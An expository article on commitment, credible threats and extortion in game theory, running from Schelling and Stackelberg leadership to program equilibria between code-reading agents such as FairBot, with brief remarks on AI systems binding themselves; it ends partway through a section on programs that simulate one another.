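# Commitment and credible threats: how agents that can bind themselves fare against exploitation

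## Threats, commitments and credibility

A commitment is an act that removes or penalises an agent's later options, so that the agent will do what it said even if it later prefers not to. Examples include an army burning the bridge behind it and a firm signing a contract with a heavy penalty for breach. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, treats commitment as a source of power in bargaining and conflict. An agent that can bind itself can make others believe threats they would otherwise ignore, and can also convince them that it will never yield to a threat.

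The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the subject its modern form in the 1950s, with wage negotiations and nuclear deterrence in mind. AI researchers have since taken it up because software may be able to bind itself in ways that people cannot. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that credible commitments can stabilise agreements that benefit everyone, but also make threats more effective.

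### Terms

A threatener announces that it will harm a target, at a cost to itself, unless the target complies. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, because he would much rather not shoot when the moment comes. If he says that he will call the police, he is announcing something he would want to do anyway, and Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, suggested the word "warning" for such cases. A warning only has to convey true information, but the target of a threat also needs a reason to believe that the threatener would act against its own interest.

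A promise is an undertaking to do what the other party wants, usually at a time when the speaker will be tempted not to. Legal textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. The right is useful to the corporation because nobody would lend to a firm that could not be sued. Most threats include a promise to withhold the harm if the target gives in, since otherwise the target would gain nothing by doing so. Promises can be as hard to make believable as threats. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear silence, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding.

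A threat or promise is credible if the other side rationally believes the speaker will carry it out, either because the speaker will want to or because the speaker can no longer avoid it.

Threats and offers can be worded identically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion observes that "Your money or your life" is robbery when it comes from a man in an alley but may be a good bargain when it comes from a drug company. The difference depends on a baseline, the outcome the target would have had without the proposal. Refusing an offer leaves the target at the baseline, while refusing a threat leaves the target below it if the threat is carried out. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay on coercion shaped this discussion, saw that the baseline can be disputed. If a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to stop in return for some service, the proposal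 is better than what the slave expects but worse than what he is owed. Game theorists mostly avoid the moral question and use as the baseline whatever would have happened if the speaker had been unable to make the proposal.

Measured against the same baseline, an agent exploits another when it gains by leaving the other worse off than it would have been without the first agent's commitment, threat or offer. Exploitation is broader than threatening, because an agent can exploit another by binding itself without making a threat.

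The last term, Nash equilibrium, means a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives the usual reason for taking it seriously. If everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would have reason to act differently, and the prediction would defeat itself. But many games have several equilibria, and the definition does not determine which one the players will reach.

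### How losing options can help

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining*, later the second chapter of his 1960 book, that in bargaining "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". In his example, a man wants to pay $16,000 for a house, but the seller knows it is worth $20,000 to the buyer. Saying that he will go no higher achieves little, since both know that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away, and the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

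The buyer is not bluffing, because he has made his claim true, which is the easiest way to get someone to believe it. He has not threatened the seller, but he may well have exploited him, since ordinary haggling would probably have led to a higher price.

Schelling listed several ways the buyer's commitment could fail. The seller may find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet called off. The seller may also commit first, with a binding vow to accept no less than $19,000. Or each may sign a binding vow and mail it before reading the other's, in which case there is no sale and both lose. And if the seller never hears of the commitment or doesn't understand it, the buyer gives up flexibility and gains nothing.

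### A threat in numbers

A small game shows what commitment does for each side. Payoffs stand in the order (threatener, target).

| What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| The threatener makes no threat | (0, 0) |
| The threatener threatens and the target gives in | (5, −5) |
| The target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | (−2, −10) |
| The target refuses and the threatener drops the threat | (0, 0) |

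Suppose first that neither agent can bind itself. We can solve the game by working backward from the last move. If the target refuses, the threatener gets −2 for carrying out the threat and 0 for dropping it, so it drops it. The target can predict this, so it refuses and gets 0 rather than the −5 it would get for giving in. The threat is therefore empty, though the threatener may still make it, since doing so doesn't change either payoff. If carrying out the act gave the threatener +1 instead of −2, the threat would be a warning, and the target would heed it without any commitment.

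Nash equilibrium alone doesn't rule out empty threats. Suppose a threatener plans to make a threat and carry it out after any refusal, and the target plans to give in. Neither gains by changing only its own plan, because the target would get −10 by refusing instead of −5 by giving in, and the threatener never has to carry out the threat, which it would regret doing. The German economist Reinhard Selten ruled out such threats with subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to be its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. According to Myerson, game theorists returned to studying the order of moves largely because of Schelling's questions about credibility.

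If the threatener can bind itself before the target chooses, so that harm automatically follows a refusal, the target loses 5 by complying and 10 by refusing. It therefore complies. The threatener gains 5 because it has given up the option to back down, which it would otherwise have used after a refusal, and it avoids the loss of 2 from carrying out the harm. In this game, the threatener doesn't need to bind itself to spare a target that complies, since harming that target would only leave the threatener worse off.

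The result reverses if the target commits first. Once the target has visibly bound itself to refuse, a threatener gets −2 if it binds itself and 0 if it leaves the target alone, so it makes no binding threat and the target keeps its 0. Schelling collected everyday examples of this defence, such as truck signs announcing that the driver cannot switch off the alarm and time locks on bank vaults. He insisted that the target must show its obstinacy before the threatener commits itself, because doing so afterwards is of no use. Decision theorists disagree about whether a target should refuse anyway when the threatener has already committed itself.

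The target's defence, too, works only if the threatener can see it. Suppose each side decides in private whether to bind itself and learns the other's decision only afterwards. A target that stays flexible will then give in to a binding threat, because that is its best response.

| | Target stays flexible | Target binds itself to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener binds itself and threatens | (5, −5) | (−2, −10) |
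| Threatener makes no threat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Binding makes no difference to the target's payoff if no threat comes, and lowers it from −5 to −10 if one does. So an unseen commitment to refuse is never better for the target than staying flexible, and is sometimes worse. The commitment can help only by changing what the threatener does, and a threatener cannot respond to a commitment it cannot observe.

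The threatener acts on its own estimate of how likely the target is to refuse. If it puts that probability at *p*, a binding threat is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 5 − 7*p*, to it on average, which is positive only while *p* is below 5/7, about 71 per cent. In general, a threat that gains *g* when it works and loses *c* when it has to be carried out has a negative expected value once the expected rate of refusal passes *g*/(*g* + *c*). Since the expectation of refusal deters the threatener, a target from a group known for refusing is protected even if it would have given in, but a target that would have refused gets no protection if threateners expect it to give in.

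This threshold does not depend on the harm done to the target, but that harm does affect the target's own choice. A target that thinks the threatener will carry out the threat with probability *r* expects a payoff of −10*r* from refusing, and gives in when *r* is above one half. Doubling the harm would lower the required probability to one quarter if the larger threat were equally believable. Schelling thought that a threat could be too large only in the sense that its size made it less believable.

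He also attacked the idea, common among game theorists at the time, that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. If the threatener's cost is 20 instead of 2, a fully bound threatener facing a rational target still collects its 5. This is correct if the target never errs and always notices the threat. Schelling acknowledged that if a mistake is possible, the threatener has to weigh the cost of carrying out a threat that the target ignored. With a cost of 20, the threshold drops from 5/7 to 1/5, and few threateners could be that sure of their target.

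### Ways of becoming bound

Schelling remarked that people and nations have many partial ways to commit themselves but no simple, universal one. The most direct is to remove the option physically, as when a driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, leaving the other car to give way. A contract attaches a penalty to backing down, as the house buyer's bet did, but it is only as firm as the third party's unwillingness to renegotiate. Delegation hands the decision to an agent with other incentives or fixed instructions, such as a negotiator whose board will not meet again for months. Reputation discourages backing down because doing so would spoil the agent's later dealings. Code can fix a response in advance. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on game theory and AI, said in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that very credible commitments are easier to imagine for AI systems than for humans,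 because people can give an AI any goals and change its source code. Programs that read one another before acting are a special case with its own theory.

### Reputation

Reputation is the commitment device most often available, because it needs neither law nor machinery. A motorist who threatens to go to court over a dented door is hard to believe, but his insurance company is more credible because its conduct in this case affects how others treat its threats in later ones. Staking a reputation works only where others can see both the demand and the outcome, so a party with no reputation of its own at stake may try to keep the talks secret.

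It is harder than it looks to settle whether the pledge makes sense for fully rational players. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a chain with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it stays out, it earns 1 and the chain earns 5. If it enters, the chain can either share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. Everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns.

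Fighting early seems sensible for the chain. A price war costs it 2, but each later competitor it deters is worth an extra 3. A chain that fought five entrants and deterred the other fifteen would earn 75, compared with 40 for sharing in all twenty towns. Reasoning backward from the last town again, as the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* does, gives the opposite result. In the last town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares, and the competitor, knowing this, enters. Fighting in the nineteenth town can't change what will happen in the twentieth, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters. Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning", and suspected that explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality.

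Two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, replied in 1982 that one could keep the assumption of full rationality by slightly relaxing the assumption of certainty. If competitors think there is a small chance that the chain will always fight, even an ordinary chain has a reason to fight, because sharing a market once would reveal that it is ordinary.

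With Selten's payoffs, a competitor stays out when it expects a fight with probability above 1/2. Let *q* be the probability a competitor assigns to facing the fighting kind of chain. In the last town only that kind will fight, so the competitor there stays out if *q* is above 1/2. One town earlier, an ordinary chain will sometimes fight in order to look tough in the last. In equilibrium it does so just often enough that a competitor who has seen the fight puts *q* at exactly 1/2. The overall probability of a fight in the nineteenth town is therefore 2*q*, and the competitor there stays out if *q* is above 1/4. The threshold halves with each earlier town, and in the first it is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If competitors start with *q* at one in a thousand, the first eleven stay out without a price war, and the chain's reputation starts to weaken only over the last nine towns.

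This restores the common-sense conclusion, but it depends on what the rare kind of chain is like, and the model assumes that this kind exists. If the chain must first choose whether to bind itself to fight, and competitors see only a noisy signal of that choice, the effect can vanish and the paradox can return.

Myerson describes another way to make a threat credible, which works even when the players have no doubts about each other's character. Two players meet twice. In the first meeting, each can gain 20 by betraying the other. The second meeting has two equilibria, a friendly one worth 50 to each player and a hostile one worth 20. If both expect any betrayal in the first meeting to lead to hostility in the second, a player who betrays gains 20 but then loses 30, so neither does. The threat of hostility is credible because hostility is an equilibrium, so a player who expects it from the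 other can't do better by being friendly.

A target can use reputation too, probably most often by saying "if I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone". In the threat game above, a target that refuses a threatener that has bound itself loses an extra 5, and each later threatener that stays away saves it 5. A refusal therefore has to deter at least two later threateners before the target comes out ahead, and it can deter them only if they hear of it and recognize the target.

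## Theorems on one side that binds itself first

In the threat game, whichever side visibly binds itself first gets its way. The general model of one-sided commitment goes back to a 1934 book on markets by the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. He considered two firms selling the same product and argued that a firm able to commit to an output before its rival chose would earn more than if both chose at once. In the general model, one player, the leader, binds itself to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes the commitment and picks its best response. Only the order of moves differs from the original game, and the payoffs stay the same. The model assumes that the leader cannot go back on its commitment and that who leads is settled outside the game.

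### A worked game

Payoffs stand in the order (leader, follower).

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | (2, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Leader plays Down | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |

If both choose at once, Up gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects Up and plays Left. Up and Left is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the leader 2 and the follower 1.

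The leader would much rather the follower played Right, but the follower will do so only if it expects Down. A leader that can bind itself to Down gets 3, even though it would never choose Down otherwise. The follower still gets 1, so it loses nothing.

The leader can do better still by binding itself to a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed odds. Suppose it plays Up with probability *p*. The follower then expects *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, so Right is a best response as long as *p* is at most one half. If the follower plays Right, the leader gets 3 + *p*, so it sets *p* at one half and gets 3.5. The follower's payoff drops to 0.5. It would have had 1 if neither player could commit, so the leader is now exploiting it.

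At even odds the follower is indifferent, so the leader gets 3.5 only if the follower chooses Right. If the follower chose Left, the leader would get 1.5, less than it would get without committing. Theorists often assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, because the leader can remove the tie with little loss. Here, playing Up with probability 0.49 makes Right strictly better for the follower and still earns the leader 3.49.

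The follower must know the odds but must not see the result of the draw. If it saw the result, it would play Left after Up and Right after Down, and the leader would average only 2.5. Guards who patrol at random likewise want burglars to know how often they come round but not when.

### Why mixed commitment cannot hurt

Committing to a single action can be a mistake. A player who commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors loses, but one who commits to equal odds on all three breaks even, just as in the ordinary game. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that in any finite two-player game with no coincidental ties in the payoffs, a leader that can commit to a mixed strategy gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The leader also gets at least as much as in any correlated equilibrium, where the players act on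 advice from a shared random device and neither gains by ignoring it.

The leader can always commit to the mixture it would have played in its favourite Nash equilibrium. If the follower also mixes in that equilibrium, at least one of the follower's actions gives the leader at least as much as the equilibrium does. The leader can then adjust its odds slightly so that the follower strictly prefers this action. It loses almost nothing by doing so, and it can still choose a different commitment if one gives it more.

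The adjustment can fail in games with ties. For example, if the follower gets the same payoff whatever happens, no choice of odds will steer it, so the leader faces a range of possible payoffs, depending on what the follower happens to choose. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that in these games the leader's range is at least as good as the range it could get in equilibrium. This does not guarantee that the leader does better than in the particular equilibrium the players would have reached.

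*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that, in two-player games without such ties, if the leader's best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise the leader would prefer some other action against that response. It could then gain by mixing in a little of that other action without changing what the follower does, so the original commitment wasn't the best one. A leader that can beat all of its equilibrium payoffs must therefore randomise to do as well as it can. In the worked game, committing to Down gives the leader more than the equilibrium does, and committing to the even mixture gives it more still.

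Finding the best mixture is easy with one follower. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006), gave a method that solves one linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, for each action of the follower. For a given action *t*, the program looks for the leader's probabilities *x*ₛ over its own actions *s* that

- maximise the leader's expected payoff, Σₛ *x*ₛ *u*_L(*s*, *t*),
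- subject to Σₛ *x*ₛ *u*_F(*s*, *t*) ≥ Σₛ *x*ₛ *u*_F(*s*, *t*′) for every other follower action *t*′,
- with the probabilities non-negative and adding up to 1.

The second line makes *t* a best response. If no mixture satisfies it, the follower will never play *t*, so the leader drops that action. The leader then compares the remaining solutions and commits to the one worth most. In the worked game, the program for Left requires *p* to be at least one half and gives the leader at most 2. The program for Right requires *p* to be at most one half and gives 3.5.

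Finding the leader's best commitment can become very hard with several followers, because the followers also respond to one another. *Leadership in singleton congestion games* deals with players who each choose one resource and suffer when others crowd onto it. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed in computer science, no fast method can even approximate the leader's best commitment reasonably well in the general case. A fast method does exist when everyone has access to the same resources and more crowding always leaves a resource's users worse off.

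### A follower that sees imperfectly

These results depend on the follower seeing the commitment exactly. Kyle Bagwell showed in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even a tiny chance of the follower misreading the leader's action removes the leader's advantage, provided that players use only pure strategies, which involve no randomising, and the follower always has a single best response.

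Suppose that in the worked game the follower misreads the leader's action 1 per cent of the time. Then the leader playing Down and the follower playing Right cannot be an equilibrium. A follower that is certain the leader plays Down will treat any sighting of Up as a misreading, and will play Right whatever it sees. The leader can then switch to Up and get 4 instead of 3. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is Up and Left, which gives the leader 2, the same as if it had no commitment power.

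Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this depends on ruling out mixed strategies. When the noise is small, there is always a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the worked game with 1 per cent noise, the leader plays Down 99 per cent of the time. A follower that sees Down plays Right. A follower that sees Up is equally likely to have seen correctly or to have misread Down, each with a probability of 0.99 per cent, and it plays Right about 49 per cent of the time. Switching to Up gains the leader 1 directly but lowers the chance of Right by one half, which reduces its payoff by 1 on average. The leader therefore has no reason to play Up more often, and it earns about 2.99.

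The reply shows that the advantage can survive noise, but the bad equilibrium remains. Van Damme and Hurkens argued that a theory of how players choose among equilibria favours the one near 3. That equilibrium is demanding, though, because a follower that sees Up is indifferent between its actions but must play each at exactly the rate that gives the leader no reason to deviate. Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave this way.

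A mixed commitment is harder to observe than an action, because one draw reveals very little about the odds. It is harder still to observe when a player's odds depend on the odds chosen by those who commit after it. For that case, *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) suggested that the players could hand their commitments to an independent party that randomises for them.

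### Extortion as a sequence of commitments

The leader in the worked game commits to an action, or to odds over actions, without regard to what the follower does. A threat needs something more, because the harm has to depend on the target's choice. Harrenstein and his co-authors therefore studied conditional commitments, in which a player fixes in advance how it will respond to the actions of those who commit after it. Their example, with payoffs again in the order (leader, follower), is this:

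| | Leader plays Left | Leader plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Follower plays Top | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Follower plays Bottom | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

Without commitment, the leader plays Left, the follower plays Top, and each gets 2. Committing to a single action doesn't help the leader, but committing to the best mixture, which plays Left with probability three-quarters, gives it 2.5. The leader gets 3 if it commits to playing Right when the follower plays Top and Left when the follower plays Bottom, because the follower then gets 0 from Top and 1 from Bottom, and so plays Bottom. Without the commitment, the threat to play Right would not be credible, since the leader would rather answer Top with Left.

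Harrenstein and colleagues define an extortion, for players who commit in a fixed order, as a list of commitments in which each player makes the best commitment it can, given what earlier players have committed to and how later ones will respond. They show that this is the same as reasoning backward through a larger game in which the moves are commitments. An "extortion" in this sense need not leave anyone worse off. It combines one promise, the response the leader wants to end up giving, with a threat for every other action.

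They also give a procedure for finding the leader's best conditional commitment in a two-player game. The leader starts with its favourite outcome and plans to answer any other action by the follower with the response that hurts the follower most. If the follower then can't do better by choosing another action, the commitment works. Otherwise the leader tries its next favourite outcome.

The leader therefore gets its favourite among the outcomes that give the follower at least its security value, the payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the first worked game, the follower can guarantee itself 0.5 by secretly tossing a coin, and the leader's best mixture leaves it with exactly that. But a leader that responds to the follower's actual move can answer Left with Down and Right with Up, so the follower gets 0 whichever move the coin picks.

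| What the leader can bind itself to | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| One action | 3 | 1 |
| A mixture of actions | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| A response to each of the follower's actions | 4 | 0 |

The last two rows assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader wants.

When commitments can be conditional, committing first never hurts a player in a two-player game. In any outcome the player would get by committing second, the other player must get at least its security value, since otherwise it would have committed to something safer. By committing first, the player can therefore aim for the same outcome and back it with threats, and may be able to do better. Even rock-paper-scissors becomes a certain win for the first player, who can commit to answering each move with the one that beats it.

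With three players, this no longer holds. In another of their examples, two allies with identical payoffs face an opponent. The opponent wants an outcome that gives her 2 and each ally 1, while the allies want one that gives each of them 2 and her 1. One ally is weak, in that nothing he does can spoil the opponent's favourite outcome. If he commits first, the opponent second and his partner last, the opponent can threaten the partner and get the outcome she wants, which leaves the weak ally with 1. If the partner commits first and the weak ally last, the partner is already bound when the opponent commits, so she has to accept 1 and the weak ally gets 2.

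Harrenstein and his co-authors also considered commitments that respond to other players' commitments as well as their actions. In a three-player example, a player who can respond only to actions never gets more than 1, because whenever he tries to steer the third player towards the outcome he wants, the second player can use a threat to deter the third. If he can also respond to the second player's commitments, he commits to cutting her payoff from 4 to at most 1 if she binds herself to the threat. She then gives up the threat and gets 3, and he gets 2. This kind of commitment protects a bystander from a threat, but the protector must be able to see what others have committed to.

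### Extortion by promising a reward

A threat can also be a promise to pay someone. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) starts from a game in which two players' interests hardly conflict. Payoffs are listed as (row player, column player).

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | (4, 4) | (8, 6) |
| Row plays Bottom | (6, 8) | (10, 10) |

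Each player has one action that is always better, and both get their best possible payoff of 10. An outsider binds himself to give the column player 3 euros whenever she plays Left, unless the row player pays the outsider 2 euros. The 3 euros would make Left always better for her, so if the row player refuses, the outcome is Bottom and Left, and he gets 6. If he pays, he keeps 8. The outsider then collects 2 euros and pays nobody, and the column player still gets 10.

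For this to work, the promised payment must exceed 2, the column player's loss from switching to Left, and the fee must be less than 4, the row player's loss if she switches. The outsider must also be bound to carry out his threat, or it would be empty. If he gains 2 when the row player pays and loses 3 when the row player refuses, the scheme has a negative expected value for him once he puts the chance of refusal above 40 per cent.

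Ramírez and her co-authors call the scheme non-coercive because it involves a reward and no punishment. But whether the row player pays or refuses, he is worse off than if there had been no proposal, so the outsider is threatening and exploiting him.

The threat can work even when the target would receive the reward himself. Suppose the column player's payoffs are changed so that she prefers Left when the row player plays Top, with (4, 6) for Top and Left and (8, 4) for Top and Right. The outsider says to the row player, "Give me 2, or I will give you 3 whenever you play Top." If he refuses, Top becomes his better action whatever she does. She foresees this and plays Left, so he ends up with 7 including the reward, whereas paying the fee leaves him with 8. The reward hurts him because she can no longer believe that he will play Bottom. *Game Manipulators* (2023) had already described a similar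 offer, in which a player pays 3 euros to avoid being promised 2.

The column player could make the same proposal herself, but she would risk more. She starts with 10 and would get 12 if he paid but only 3 if he refused. Since she would gain 2 or lose 7, a chance of refusal above 2/9, about 22 per cent, would deter her.

Ramírez and colleagues classify games with two players and two actions each by how the players rank the outcomes. They find that 56.25 per cent are vulnerable to the scheme that rewards the other player, and about 17 per cent to the one that rewards the target. The vulnerable games are those with a single pure equilibrium that gives at least one player its best outcome. Games whose equilibrium gives both players their best outcome are the most vulnerable, since an extortioner can target either one. These percentages are shares of game types, calculated as if payoffs were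 random, so they don't measure how often real dealings are vulnerable. The analysis also assumes that everyone is self-interested and knows that everyone else is rational.

It also leaves out counter-offers, and one would help the row player in the main example. He could refuse the outsider and promise the column player slightly more than 1 euro for playing Right. She would then stay with Right, the outsider would pay nothing, and the row player would keep almost 9 euros, more than the 8 he gets by giving in. The outsider could prevent this by promising her more than 4 euros instead of 3, which would make outbidding him cost the row player more than giving in. But the outsider would then lose more if the row player refused anyway. Both sides need a way to make their promises binding, and smart contracts, programs that pay out automatically on a public ledger, are one candidate.

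### When the follower gains

A leader chooses the commitment that is best for itself, so the follower gains only when that commitment also benefits the follower. This happens in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Without commitment, both defect. A leader that can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the follower does will make that commitment, and both get 3.

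The follower can lose its gain if the leader can also randomise. The leader can then commit to defecting two times in three when the follower cooperates. The follower expects 1 from cooperating, the same as from defecting, while the leader expects about 4.33. A leader can keep more of the joint gain when it can make finer commitments.

In markets, the effect of committing first depends largely on what the firms commit to. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output. If they choose outputs at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm commits to 6 first, the other cuts back to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. The leader exploits its rival by committing to a larger output, which leads the rival to produce less.

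Suppose the firms instead sell similar but not identical products and compete on price, with each selling 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If they choose prices simultaneously, both charge 4 and earn 32. If one leads, it commits to a slightly higher price, about 4.29, and the follower undercuts it at about 4.07. The leader then earns about 32.1 and the follower about 33.2, so both gain from the leader's commitment, but the follower gains more. In the talk *Leadership Games*, von Stengel described a general pattern in which two firms in identical positions either both would like to lead or both would rather follow.

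## Theorems on two sides that bind themselves with programs

A leader can gain a lot from a conditional commitment, but only if the other player has not already made one. If both try to commit at once, and each wants its commitment to depend on the other's, each seems to have to wait for the other to commit first.

In a program game, each player submits a computer program without seeing the other's. Each program then receives the text of the other and chooses an action. Players can't change their programs after submitting them, so the programs are commitments. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

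Researchers invented this setting several times from the 1980s onwards, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld calls the setting a fairly literal model of what could happen when different parties hand decisions to AI systems and publish the code. He also compares it more loosely to governments, whose laws and constitutions outsiders can read, so that a policy of not negotiating with terrorists is somewhat like a line in a country's source code.

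### Copies that recognise each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The rule isn't circular, because the program can compare the texts without working out what the other program will do.

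The two programs' texts must match exactly for this to work. An extra space in one program makes both defect, and so does a harmless rewording, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". The players would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which is hard if they write their programs separately or the game is more complicated. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle".

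Looser checks of the text are easy to abuse. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched each other for particular words, and he thought the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. A robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan that this kind of robustness has no agreed formal definition.

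### Almost anything can be an equilibrium

The same trick works for many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Choose any outcome that the players could reach together, possibly by randomising, and have each player submit a program that does the following:

- If the other program is the expected one, play your part in the chosen outcome.
- If it is anything else, play whatever holds the other player down to its security value.

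A player who deviates then gets at most its security value, so it has no reason to deviate if the chosen outcome gives it at least that much. No equilibrium can give a player less, because the player could always submit a program that ignores the other program and plays a strategy that guarantees its security value. Tennenholtz proved this for program games. Game theorists call it a folk theorem, after an older result about repeated games that was common knowledge in the field before anyone published it.

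Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet showed something similar in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010) without relying on programs. In any two-player game, simple conditional commitments can support every feasible outcome that gives both players at least their security values. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can choose to play the original game without one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the security value is 1. Defecting guarantees a player at least that, and the other player can hold it to that by defecting too. Mutual cooperation at 3 each is therefore an equilibrium, but so are many lopsided deals:

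| How often the first player cooperates | How often the second player cooperates | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 3 | 3 |
| 60 per cent of the time | Always | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| One time in three | Always | about 4.33 | 1 |

The last row is the split that a leader could impose by committing first. Neither player moves first here, but the split is still an equilibrium, just as 3 to 3 is. If the second player submits any other program, the first player's program always defects, and the second player again gets at most 1. Accepting the split gives the second player exactly 1, which leaves it indifferent, but the first player can make it strictly prefer to accept by taking slightly less. If the first player defects 65 per cent of the time, it gets 4.3 and the second player gets 1.05.

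The squeezed player in this game is no worse off than if nobody could commit, but players in other games can be, because a player's security value can be well below what it would get without commitments. In the threat game, the target gets 0 if nobody can commit, but its security value is −5, since the threatener can force it to choose between giving in and something worse. In one program equilibrium, the threatener's program punishes refusal and the target's program gives in, so the threatener gets 5 and the target gets −5. In another, the target's program always refuses and the threatener's program leaves it alone, so each gets 0. Readable code makes both the threat and the refusal credible, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs.

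Players may also fail to reach any of these equilibria. If each submits a program that demands the larger share, neither program faces the counterpart it was written for, and both players get 1. Programs that can renegotiate might avoid some of this loss. Oesterheld made the general point on AXRP in 2023 that more opportunities to reach good equilibria often mean more equilibria, which typically makes it harder to settle on one.

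### Programs that look for proofs

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) uses logic instead of comparing the programs' texts. Its basic program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Differences in spacing or wording no longer matter, because they don't change what FairBot can prove about the other program's behaviour.

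FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that its proof system proves only true statements. The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so one might expect both proof searches to fail.

They succeed because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Under this theorem, if a proof system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" for some statement *P*, it can also prove *P* itself. Here, *P* is the statement that both copies cooperate.

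1. If *P* is provable, each copy will find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each copy will then cooperate, so *P* is true.
3. The proof system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of the argument still works when each program checks only proofs up to some length, as long as both limits are high enough, even if they differ.

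How a program fares depends heavily on which statement it tries to prove. Suppose a "generous" program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, by the same argument from Löb's theorem that makes two FairBots cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when the generous program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must play opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and the generous program cooperates. With the payoffs used here, FairBot gets 5 and the generous program gets 0, so cooperating by default leaves a program open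 to exploitation.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn it 5 instead of 3. A variant called PrudentBot avoids this by also checking that the other program would defect against a pure defector. For this check, PrudentBot has to prove that the other program's search for a proof will fail, which requires assuming that the other program's proof system contains no contradictions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that system cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot needs a stronger one. Players who use proofs must therefore coordinate to some extent on their proof systems, since a program that relies on too strong a system may be hard for others to reason about.

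Proofs may also be infeasible when the program is a large neural network, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out. One response is to have language models write and read ordinary code instead, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Another is to run the other program and see what it does.

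### Programs that run one another

The obvious program of this kind runs the other player's program and copies its action. As before, it works for a leader because the follower then cooperates too. But if both players submit it, the programs keep running each other and never finish.

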